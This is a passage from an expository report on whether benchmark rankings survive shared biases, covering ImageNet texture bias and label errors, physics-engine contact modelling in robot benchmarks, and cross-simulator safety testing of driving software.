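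This is the best evidence that findings made on ImageNet held beyond ImageNet. It applies only to the designs, because the networks were new. The nine designs were landmarks, some separated by large gaps in accuracy, and Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that the order of closely matched models is less certain. They also note that in earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller, older datasets, although the correlation was still strong.

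The teams behind these results overlap. Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt worked on both the new test set and the similarity study, and both studies used the same collection of models. Moritz Hardt worked on the similarity study and ImageNot.

### Weaknesses that the scores did not show

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros warned that image datasets have their own biases. When they took classifiers trained on one popular dataset and tested them on others, accuracy fell by nearly 50% on average, according to Jiang and colleagues. ImageNet's size and careful curation were meant to reduce this problem, but large losses remained. Salaudeen and Hardt report that standard ImageNet models lost 40–45% in accuracy on ObjectNet, a 2019 test set that varies the viewpoint, rotation and background of objects.

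The way people chose ImageNet's photographs may have hidden weaknesses in models trained on them. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by selecting web images from their captions alone, and models trained on the original did significantly worse on this version. They argue that ImageNet's workers, who could see each image before accepting it, favored stereotypical examples of a class. Selecting by caption reduces this bias. Because ImageNet's training and test images share the bias, a model's score on ImageNet doesn't show how much the model depends on stereotypical images.

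The best-known shared weakness is a bias towards texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They showed these to people and to four standard convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the usual type of image classifier at the time. When answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while the networks did so between 17% and 43% of the time.

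The training images were at least partly responsible. Geirhos and colleagues trained one of the same designs, ResNet-50, on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. They also tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which reached a top-5 accuracy of 70% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10% on the repainted version. A model could therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without recognizing the overall shapes of objects.

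The most famous evidence of a shared flaw in ImageNet models came from a test that has flaws of its own. Many later studies reused its 1,280 conflicting images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture often fills the background as well as the object, which strengthens that cue. The human volunteers also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary models' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), volunteers often disagreed about what the textures were, with an agreement score of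 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. They also cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. On those images ResNet-50 kept only 28% of its accuracy, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that these networks rely on local shape, not texture. Their test isn't neutral either, since they mostly used images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. But both experiments suggest that standard ImageNet training produced networks that depend on small-scale detail much more than people do.

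Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested whether better ImageNet scores had also made models more robust. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images, including noise, blur, snow and fog, each at five levels of severity. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they measured how much each corruption added to a model's error and compared this with AlexNet:

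relative corruption error = (error on corrupted images − error on clean images) / (the same difference for AlexNet)

ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of clean images, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. But its average relative corruption error was 105%, meaning that corruption added slightly more to its error than to AlexNet's. Years of progress on the benchmark had barely changed this weakness. Some larger designs did better, such as ResNeXt-101 at 80%, so the weakness varied between models.

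The labels were another shared source of error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 5,440 suspicious validation images and showed each to five workers. The workers rejected the given label for 2,916 of them, or about 6% of the validation set. After experts reviewed a sample that included images the program had not flagged, the estimate rose to nearly 20%. Many of these images are ambiguous, for example because they show more than one of the classes.

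Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 images for which workers agreed on a better label, NASNet-large fell from first place under the old labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Part of this reversal is automatic, because a model that repeats the old label on such an image must be wrong under the new one. The selection may also have favored the ResNet family, since the program used a ResNet-50's predictions to find the images. Still, the models with the best scores had reproduced more of the labeling mistakes, so some of their apparent skill came from matching ImageNet's errors.

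### How a ranking survives a shared bias

As with robot policies, a loss that two models share doesn't change their order. The order changes only if the leader's extra loss is larger than its lead. In the table above, ResNet-152 led AlexNet by 21.8 points and lost slightly less, so its lead grew to 23. PNASNet-large led NASNet-large by only 0.4 points and lost 0.4 points more, which erased its lead.

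Recht and colleagues give a simple model of why the losses might be so similar. Each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between skill and difficulty, through the cumulative normal distribution Φ. Averaging over all the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

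A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers every accuracy but leaves the more skilled classifier ahead. For example, if the quantity inside Φ falls by 0.4 for both classifiers, accuracies of 80% and 70% become 67% and 55%. The lead grows slightly, from 10 to 12 points, as leads tended to on the real test set.

Recht and colleagues don't claim that this explanation is true. It assumes that one number can describe a classifier's skill and that the same images are hard for every classifier. A bias that all classifiers share fits the second assumption, because images that conflict with the bias are harder for all of them.

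A stable ranking is therefore very weak evidence about whether the models share a bias. Researchers found the weaknesses by comparing the models with something outside the benchmark, such as human viewers or corrected labels. A stable safety ranking can help someone choose between two systems, but both could still be too dangerous to use.

### Do newer models have the same weaknesses?

Some newer image models still rely on local detail, though better training has reduced this. In the shuffling test by Burgert and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy, up from 28% with standard training. A version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, kept 76%, the same as people, but EfficientNet, another newer design, kept only 24%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard image models still mostly follow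 texture when it conflicts with shape, and that adding guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape. That experiment also relied on conflicting cues, so some of the earlier objections to such tests may apply to it.

ImageNet scores have become less informative as models have improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced more careful labels for the validation set. Gains on the original labels closely tracked gains on the new ones among weaker models, but less closely among stronger models. Several models already matched the new labels more often than the original labels did.

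Recent evidence on rankings is mixed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a review of what benchmark scores can support, finds that several ways of scoring ImageNet rank models in largely the same order, although finer comparisons depend on the scoring method. For models trained on both images and text, *LOVM* (2023) reports that ImageNet rankings failed to capture how the order changed from one dataset to another. ImageNot trained every design on the same new data, whereas models that people download today often differ in their training data as well. Those differences can also give models different weaknesses, so their rankings may be less stable.

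### What the precedent can say about robots

A similar pattern has appeared in robotics. Jiang and colleagues found that redrawing a benchmark's fixed starting positions barely changed scores, but varying the positions more widely lowered them. The ImageNet findings give some reason to expect that large differences between robot policies will hold on a new platform more often than their success rates will. They also suggest that a benchmark can stay useful for comparing policies for years without revealing a weakness that most of them share.

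The comparison is limited because a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next photograph. A robot's actions change what its camera sees next, so a small mistake can put it in a situation that its training never covered. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the robot can't recover from a mistake. A policy that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the task in 37% of attempts, while one that is right 98% of the time will complete it in only 13%. A one-point loss in accuracy that hardly matters in image classification could therefore matter a great deal in robotics.

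Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested sequences of gradually changing images. When the change was in size, a ResNet-18 changed its answer from one frame to the next 15.6% of the time. For a classifier, each switch is at worst one more wrong answer. A switch might make a robot reach for the wrong object, or the robot might look again from a better angle and correct itself. Tests on fixed photographs can't show which is more likely, so they can't show whether two policies would rank the same once each policy's actions affect the images it receives.

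ImageNet also has no equivalent of the physics engine or the robot arm, and its labels describe what is in a picture, not a sequence of events. None of these studies can show whether a simulator calculates collision forces correctly.

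## How MuJoCo and other physics engines enter robot results

Most of what a physics engine calculates follows textbook mechanics, so engines should agree on it. They differ mainly in how they model contact, which robots need for most tasks, including walking and lifting objects.

### One step of a simulation

An engine advances time in short steps, which last 2 milliseconds in LIBERO and RoboCasa and 4 milliseconds in RoboTwin 2.0. A single action by the policy covers tens of these steps, according to Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. In each step, the engine:

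1. works out where every part of the robot is from its joint angles
2. checks which bodies touch or overlap
3. calculates the forces at those contacts
4. adds up all the forces to get the accelerations, then updates velocities and positions

MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, gives the equation of motion as

M·a + c = τ + Jᵀ·f

Here a is the acceleration of the joints, and M describes the robot's mass and inertia. The term c covers gravity and forces that arise from the robot's own motion, such as centrifugal force. The motors supply most of τ. The contact forces are f, and the matrix Jᵀ converts them into their effects on the joints. Once the engine knows f, it can solve for a and move forward by one step of length h:

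new velocity = old velocity + h × a

new position = old position + h × new velocity

The documentation calls the calculation of f "the hard part".

### Why contact needs an approximation

Engines usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid. In the ideal model, a rigid foot and a rigid floor can't overlap, and the floor can push on the foot only when they touch and can never pull it. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey of the main engines, adds two laws of friction. Coulomb's law limits friction to a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together, and the maximum dissipation principle states that friction removes as much energy from sliding as it can.

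These rules don't always determine a single set of contact forces. If a rigid four-legged robot stands on a rigid floor, many ways of sharing its weight among the feet would keep it still. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, 2026) explains that the program solving for the forces then has to select one. The standard formulation with friction is also NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly when there are many contacts. Engines therefore relax at least one of the rules.

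According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), MuJoCo keeps the friction laws but relaxes the rule about gaps, while Bullet and PhysX keep the rule about gaps but simplify friction, so a foot can slip more easily in some directions than in others.

### A foot on a floor

When a simulated robot stands still in MuJoCo, its feet sink slightly into the floor. With the same contact settings, the depth doesn't depend on the robot's mass. On a real floor that behaved like a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per meter, a 10-kilogram robot would sink by about 1 millimeter and a 20-kilogram robot by about 2 millimeters.

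If the foot slides, the error reverses and the floor can push on the foot without touching it. The gap between them is roughly the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, a coefficient of 1 and a speed of 0.5 meters per second, the gap is about 1 millimeter.

MuJoCo's developers regard both rigid and soft contact as approximations of reality. They argue that all real materials deform and that engineers usually make the parts of a robot that touch things soft. A foot resting on a soft surface does rise a little as it starts to slide. Other researchers are less satisfied. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) credits MuJoCo's robustness for its popularity in reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error, but says the gap between the engine and reality still limits its use in robotics. It also notes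 that RaiSim, another engine, removes MuJoCo's artificial softness but has less robust numerical methods.

Engines also differ in how quickly they correct an overlap. PhysX treats contact as hard and pushes overlapping bodies apart within a single step, up to a speed limit that users can set. If a foot ends a step 2 millimeters inside the floor, moving it out within one 4-millisecond step takes a speed of 0.5 meters per second. MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps. If the correction takes 40 milliseconds, the foot needs to move at only 0.05 meters per second.

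Contact duration matters for safety because it determines the force of a collision. Suppose part of an arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms hits a person at 0.5 meters per second and stops. The average force is 25 newtons if stopping takes 40 milliseconds and 250 newtons if it takes 4 milliseconds. A safety test with a limit of 100 newtons would record a dangerous collision only in the second case, although the policy did the same thing in both.

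The engines still agree in many situations. *RFW-W* (2026) reports an experiment that dropped 2,257 simulated objects from three heights in PyBullet, MuJoCo, Genesis and Isaac Sim. Each object passed or failed depending on how far it moved, rotated and sank into the floor. The result was the same in all four engines for 81% of the objects.

MuJoCo and Genesis agreed most closely, on 94% of the objects. Genesis solves for contact forces the way MuJoCo does, according to *Rigid constraint model* in the Genesis World documentation, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Some simulators share even more, and *ComFree-Sim* (2026) lists MJX and MJWarp as built on MuJoCo, and Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim as built on PhysX.

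### How a contact error changed benchmark scores

Zhou and colleagues traced a single contact error through to a benchmark's results. They recorded every physics step while the LingBot-VA policy attempted the tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, which runs on PhysX. In one attempt, the policy put a can into a basket and let go. The can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 meters per second within one step, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark counted this as a failure by the policy.

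The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1. The engine's distance calculation treated very small triangles as if they had no area, and thin walls contain such triangles. PhysX therefore calculated that the can and the basket overlapped by about 2 centimeters when they weren't touching, and it removed the whole overlap at once. This kind of event occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers. RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations often failed in the same way.

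Zhou and colleagues also placed the same can in the same basket at 300 positions, without a robot. The can flew out in 91% of cases in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo. These rates also depended on the engines' settings. Limiting the speed at which PhysX separates bodies to 0.1 meters per second reduced its rate to zero, and making MuJoCo's contacts respond faster raised its rate to 42%.

With the threshold corrected, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts on the five tasks, up from 89. Its results on 39 other tasks barely changed. The correction also changed the ranking of five models. A policy called HyVLA had ranked first in the original engine, but in the repaired engine all five ranked in the same order as on a real robot. On RoboDojo, another benchmark that uses PhysX, correcting for such events left the order of eight models unchanged.

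These events were rare in the MuJoCo benchmarks, with 2 in 400 attempts on LIBERO and 5 in 300 on RoboCasa. LIBERO has a different fault in 650 of its 2,000 stored starting states, where an object begins partly inside the floor or a table and MuJoCo pushes it out. The objects settle before the policy acts, and the policy Zhou and colleagues tested did about as well from these states as from the others.

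These errors affected success rates, and they would have had a larger effect on a safety test that counted thrown objects. The test would have counted a hazard created by the engine as one caused by the policy.

### Errors in the standard Gym tasks

Since 2016, reinforcement learning researchers have compared methods on a set of MuJoCo tasks from the software library Gym. The Farama Foundation, which now maintains the library as Gymnasium, says that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used the tasks. It also says that the robot models date from around 2012 and are unrealistic. Several tasks contained errors that lasted through more than one version.

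| Task | Error | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 84 of the 111 numbers it observed were always zero | Versions 2 and 3, when run with MuJoCo 2.0 |
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | The right foot had a friction of 0.9 and the left foot 1.9 | Until version 5 |
| Ant and Humanoid | The robot also received its reward for staying upright when it had fallen | Until version 5 |
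| Humanoid | The penalty for large contact forces was always zero | Version 4 |

The 84 numbers were contact forces. In GitHub's *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users reported that all of them were zero, even though some should have been above zero because the ant was standing on the ground. Six of the 84 described the fixed world rather than the robot and would have been zero anyway, so the policy lost 78 useful readings. Ant's reward includes a penalty for large contact forces, and the zeros removed that too. According to the task's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Ant*, version 4 left out the contact readings by default and version 5 restored them.

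The reward given to fallen robots probably had a smaller effect. By default, an attempt ends as soon as the robot falls, so a policy could collect the undeserved reward (1 point in Ant, 5 in Humanoid) only once per fall. However, the Farama Foundation reports that robots have learned faster since the correction.

The missing penalty in Humanoid is more relevant to safety. A policy trained on version 4 could stamp on the floor or crash into it without being penalized, even if its developers believed they were discouraging hard impacts. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* says that users of version 3 and earlier had reported contact forces stuck at zero with newer releases of MuJoCo, which would have removed the penalty in those versions too.

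These errors were in the tasks, or in how the tasks read values from the engine, not in MuJoCo's contact model. They spread the way an engine error would, because labs downloaded the same tasks.

In the GitHub discussion, one user asked whether anyone could still trust papers that had used the faulty set-up. Another user, tarod13, replied that comparing results across MuJoCo versions was pointless, but that comparisons between methods on the same version were as valid as any others. This argument supports the claim that method A beat method B on that version, but not the use of the scores as measurements of anything else. The next reply suggested that the better method under MuJoCo 2.0 might be the worse one under version 1.5. The ranking could change, for example, if B made better use of contact readings once the ant could sense them.

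The argument does not support claims that a failure is absent. If a policy would fall because it misinterpreted a contact reading, no lab could have discovered this while the readings were always zero.

Two studies can report the same task version number but have used different tasks. Release 0.21 of Gym slightly changed the humanoid's body without changing the task's version number, and the Farama Foundation warns that results from before and after the release are not comparable.

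### What happened when researchers changed the engine

Researchers can measure an engine's influence by moving a trained policy to another engine and changing nothing else. In practice, the move often also changes default settings, the time step, or details of the scene.

In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds*, Christen, Hilliges and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated Panda arm in Bullet to take objects from a person's hand, then rebuilt the test scenes in Isaac Gym. For comparison, they tested GA-DDPG, an earlier method for grasping tabletop objects, both in its original form and after further training on handovers. The table shows the results when the person's hand had stopped before the robot moved.

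| Policy | Success in Bullet | Success in Isaac Gym | Hit the hand in Bullet | Hit the hand in Isaac Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christen and colleagues | 75.2% | 44.2% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| GA-DDPG | 50.0% | 19.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| GA-DDPG with handover training | 57.2% | 11.8% | 6.5% | 6.3% |

All the success rates were much lower in Isaac Gym than in Bullet. The new policy still ranked first, but the two versions of GA-DDPG swapped ranks, so extra training that had helped in Bullet seemed harmful in Isaac Gym. The rate of collisions with the hand, which matters most for safety, hardly changed. One likely reason is that hitting the hand depends mainly on where the arm goes, while keeping hold of an object depends on friction and contact. The new policy dropped the object in 13% of attempts in Bullet and 41% in Isaac Gym.

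The collision rate was less stable when the person and the robot moved at the same time, and for the original GA-DDPG it rose from 9% to 16%. The physics also can't explain the whole loss of success, because Christen and colleagues found that their policy often started its grasp at the wrong moment in Isaac Gym. Replacing that decision with a fixed delay raised success from 44% to 54%. In a small trial on a real arm, the new policy again beat the original GA-DDPG, succeeding in 82 of 120 handovers compared with 54.

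A single default setting can make a policy fail in another physics engine. *SKooP* (D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, then tested it in MuJoCo. Isaac Gym sets the inertia of the motors' spinning parts to zero by default, and the robot failed in MuJoCo with the same value. With a small positive value, no attempt failed, even with much less friction than in training. The robot followed forward and sideways commands about equally well in both engines, but its error on turning commands was roughly two to three times as large in MuJoCo.

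In other cases, a problem can seem to come from the engine when it was already there. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, tested a way of making a simulated humanoid move more smoothly. In one long training run in MuJoCo, the robot's joint acceleration was 59.5% lower than with an earlier method. In Isaac Lab, with the same robot body, it was only 2.2% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. But when they repeated the MuJoCo training from scratch with three random seeds (the numbers that set the chance elements of training), the reduction averaged only 7.2% and was not statistically significant. Most of the gain disappeared without a change of engine, so this experiment can't show that the engine removed it.

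Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that random seeds and different implementations of the same algorithm can distort comparisons between reinforcement learning methods. A lab that changes physics engines therefore needs several training runs on each to separate the engine's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

Fu and colleagues suspect that differences in the time step explain much of the gap between simulators. They lengthened MuJoCo's step from 3 milliseconds to about 17 and retrained the policy. Joint acceleration rose nearly fivefold, so smoothness scores from simulators with different steps aren't comparable. The test doesn't show that the original advantage would have remained in Isaac Lab with a matching step.

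MuJoCo's documentation describes the time step as "perhaps the single most important parameter" that users can adjust. MuJoCo also offers several methods for advancing time, including one added in September 2026. Two labs that use MuJoCo can therefore simulate different motion if they choose different settings.

Some policies have moved between engines with little loss. *UniLab* (2026) reports that policies transferred in both directions between a version of MuJoCo and another simulator, MotrixSim, with small changes in performance and no adaptation. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), a policy trained to grasp mugs in PhysX almost never knocked one over in Newton, another engine. That test used simplified shapes for the fingers and the mug's handle and standardized the lift after the grasp, so it is evidence that the robot's approach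 transferred but weaker evidence that its grip did.

### What randomizing the physics can cover

Many labs try to allow for errors in a simulator by randomizing its physics during training. They vary properties such as friction and mass, so that the policy has to work under a range of conditions. In simplified form, an engine is a function F that calculates the next state of the world:

next state = F(current state, action, physical parameters)

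Randomization varies the parameters but leaves F the same. It can prepare a policy for a heavier load or a slipperier floor if F represents these conditions well enough, but it can't produce behavior that F doesn't allow. In the foot example, varying the robot's mass in MuJoCo would not change how far the foot sinks, and varying the friction would not remove the gap under a sliding foot.

Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example of this limit in *PaletteSim*. They compared a recording of a real box toss with predictions from MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim, trying different masses for the box. The closest prediction still missed the landing point by 7.0 millimeters. They then trained a neural network on motion from all four engines, with an extra input that varies the contact response between them. Adjusting this input reduced the error to 0.1 millimeters.

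That result comes from a single toss, and the researchers adjusted the input to fit it. A better test used 85 tosses not used in the fitting. On these, the adjustable response reduced prediction error by 8.1% compared with the best fixed setting for a single engine. On recordings of a real Unitree G1 humanoid walking, the reduction was 20.4%. Mixing engines helped in both cases, but much less than it did on the single toss.

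Son and colleagues also trained two walking policies. They trained the first in their own simulator, varying both the contact response and the physical parameters, and the second in MJWarp, varying only the physical parameters. On a real G1, the first policy followed the commanded path with 25.9% less error than the second. The two simulators differ in other ways too, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from varying the contact response.

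The line between parameters and equations isn't completely sharp. MuJoCo's contact response time is a setting, and changing it made the engine throw Zhou and colleagues' can far more often. A lab that randomized such settings could cover some differences between engines without adding a second engine.

In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue that too much randomization makes policies overly cautious, and that many teams now prefer to match one simulator closely to their robot. The resulting settings may not work in another engine, which makes it hard to switch. The researchers, some of whom work at the robot maker Apptronik, call this "simulator lock-in". In their own project, they trained a humanoid to walk in Isaac Lab, trained a second policy in MuJoCo to reproduce its movements, and then used the second policy on the real robot. This made it easier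 to use two simulators, but it didn't test whether the first policy would have worked unchanged in MuJoCo.

Adding engines can't cover effects that all of them leave out. Son and colleagues note that none of their four engines, as they set them up, modeled slack in a robot's joints or bodies that deform. A policy could pass its tests in all four engines and still be dangerous if joint slack made an arm overshoot and hit someone.

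## Safety tests repeated in a second driving simulator

Researchers have taken tests of driver-assistance software that produced safety failures in one simulator and rerun them in another. Many of the failures did not recur. Either the first simulator had produced a false alarm or the second had missed a real hazard, and the simulations alone can't show which.

### How a search finds failures

A test scenario describes how a traffic situation starts and develops. For example, a car drives down a straight street while a pedestrian steps out from the right. The tester leaves some quantities open, such as the car's speed, and a program looks for values that make the driving software fail. Random values would waste many simulations on uneventful drives, so search-based testing uses the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones.

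A fitness function measures how close a scenario came to failure, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. A genetic algorithm simulates a group of random scenarios and favors those that came closest. It makes new scenarios by combining values from two old ones, such as the speed from one and the pedestrian's position from the other, and by changing some values slightly. After many rounds, most of the remaining scenarios are near misses or crashes. A separate rule, the oracle, determines which count as failures, usually by comparing the fitness with a fixed limit.

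This process also finds the simulator's faults. If a simulated car handles sharp bends worse than a real car would, the search will produce many roads with sharp bends, and the car's failures on them may not recur elsewhere.

### One pedestrian-warning system in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, a system that warns the driver about pedestrians but doesn't brake. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting position. It looked for scenarios in which the pedestrian came close to the car and to the area where PeVi should give a warning, with little time left before a collision.

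A scenario was critical if the car came within 1 meter of the pedestrian or within half a second of a collision. A critical scenario was a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. In each simulator, 40 searches produced 400 scenarios, all of them critical. PeVi missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios. The totals were almost the same, but individual scenarios often had different outcomes when the researchers ran them in the other simulator.

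| Simulator used for the search | Safety violations found | Still violations in the other simulator | Same verdict in both, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 211 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 376 (94%) |

A lab would have found that its failures held up well in the second simulator if it had started with Pro-SiVIC, but poorly if it had started with PreScan. Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough, and 45 because PeVi now detected the pedestrian. In 38 scenarios, however, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed them in Pro-SiVIC.

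The two simulators also led to different explanations of when PeVi fails. Most violations in PreScan involved a car driving faster than 68 km/h, while most in Pro-SiVIC depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only condition that held in both was that PeVi failed in every scenario where the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

Borg and colleagues removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes alike, but the pedestrians still looked and moved differently. PeVi also lost about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, so the researchers ran each scenario there 20 times and used the most common result. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how they connected PeVi to the simulators. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original PreScan tests, so the team repeating them on a new platform was not fully independent.

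### Digital siblings

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) proposed combining the results of two simulators, which they call digital siblings. They used the BeamNG and Udacity simulators to test neural networks that keep a car in its lane. BeamNG models the car's body as flexible, while Udacity models it as rigid.

The method first runs a separate search in each simulator for roads on which the car leaves its lane. It then runs each road in the other simulator and sorts the roads into a grid by their number of turns and their sharpest bend. It multiplies the two simulators' failure rates in each cell. If 80% of a cell's roads fail in BeamNG and 50% fail in Udacity, the combined score is 40%. If none fail in one simulator, the score is zero, however many fail in the other.

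Biagiola and colleagues compared these scores with failures in a third simulator, which models a small self-driving car called the Donkey Car. They tested three networks, each trained in two ways. In four of the six cases, the combined score correlated better with the third simulator's failure rates than the score from BeamNG or Udacity alone. In the clearest case, the correlation was 0.71 for the combined score, 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In another case, the combined score correlated slightly less well than either simulator's own score.

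BeamNG's results had a higher correlation with the Donkey results than Udacity's did in five of the six cases, even though Udacity and the Donkey simulator both use the Unity game engine and NVIDIA's PhysX. For lane-keeping, other differences, such as how the cars steer or how the road looks, may matter more than the physics engine.

### Searching in two simulators at once

With digital siblings, each search can spend its whole budget on roads that fail in only one simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compare the simulators during the search instead. Their method, MultiSim, works as follows:

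1. Generate 20 random roads, each described by the lengths and angles of its segments.
2. Drive each road in both simulators and record how far the car strayed from the center of its lane.
3. Give each road four scores: the largest deviation in each simulator, the difference between those deviations, and how much the road differs from earlier ones.
4. Favor roads with large deviations, a small difference and a new shape. One road beats another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.
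5. Combine and alter the best roads, replace some of the weaker ones with random roads, and repeat from step 2 until time runs out.
6. Report a road as a failure only if the car strayed more than 2.2 meters in both simulators.

Sorokin and colleagues then reran a sample of the reported failures five times in a third simulator. They called a failure valid only if it occurred in all five runs.

The MultiSim paper gives the example of a 70-meter road with two sharp bends and a gentle one. The car left its lane in the BeamNG and Donkey simulators but not in Udacity. To illustrate what MultiSim would do with each pair of simulators, suppose the largest deviations were 2.6 meters in BeamNG, 2.4 in Donkey and 1.5 in Udacity. These numbers are invented.

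| Pair used in the search | Difference in deviation | MultiSim's verdict | Check in the third simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG and Donkey | 0.2 m | Failure | Passes in Udacity, so not valid |
| BeamNG and Udacity | 1.1 m | No failure | None |
| Donkey and Udacity | 0.9 m | No failure | None |

Every pair leads to the road being discarded, although the car left its lane in two of the three simulators. A majority vote would have kept the road.

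The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems: DAVE-2, a convolutional network; ViT, which uses a transformer; and TCP, which also receives a planned path. On average, 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 70% for MultiSim.

Much of the gap between 47% and 70% comes from how the researchers checked the failures. A failure found in one simulator had to recur in two others, while a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. If each extra simulator independently confirmed 68.5% of failures, requiring two confirmations instead of one would lower the rate to 47%, even if MultiSim's search were no better. Failures found with digital siblings were checked the same way as MultiSim's, so the five-point difference between those two methods is a fairer measure of what the new search added.

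The results also varied widely around the averages. When MultiSim searched with BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures it found were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 26% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figures were 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair did, but also many more invalid ones.

Sorokin and colleagues did not trace the causes of disagreement in detail, but they noticed that Udacity's car couldn't steer as sharply as the other two. That could explain many of the failures that occurred only in Udacity. If so, those failures would be false alarms unless the car being tested steers like Udacity's.

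### When the same test passes and fails in one simulator

Two simulators can also appear to disagree because one of them gives different results from run to run. Software engineers call a test flaky when its result varies in this way. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied five set-ups that used BeamNG or CARLA. In one example, they ran the same CARLA scenario twice, and the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in the other.

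The share of tests that passed on some runs and failed on others ranged from 1%, in a set-up that tested only lane-keeping, to 74%, depending on the set-up and the measure of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found about a third of CARLA scenarios to be potentially flaky. Possible causes include the physics calculations, the rendering and programs that run in parallel, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026).

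Suppose a scenario fails with probability p in one simulator and q in another. If researchers run it once in each, the verdicts will differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If a test fails half the time in each simulator, the two verdicts differ half the time even though the simulators behave identically. If it always fails in one and never in the other, the verdicts always differ, and the disagreement is real. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by running the test many times in both simulators and comparing the failure rates. Borg and colleagues describe repeated runs only for Pro-SiVIC, so random variation between runs could explain some of the disagreements they report.

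Variation between repeated runs probably explains less of the disagreement between simulators in the MultiSim study. Sorokin and colleagues drove 16 roads ten times in each simulator. The car's largest deviation varied by less than 0.7 meters, and there were no failures. However, these roads had gentler bends than many of the roads the searches produced.

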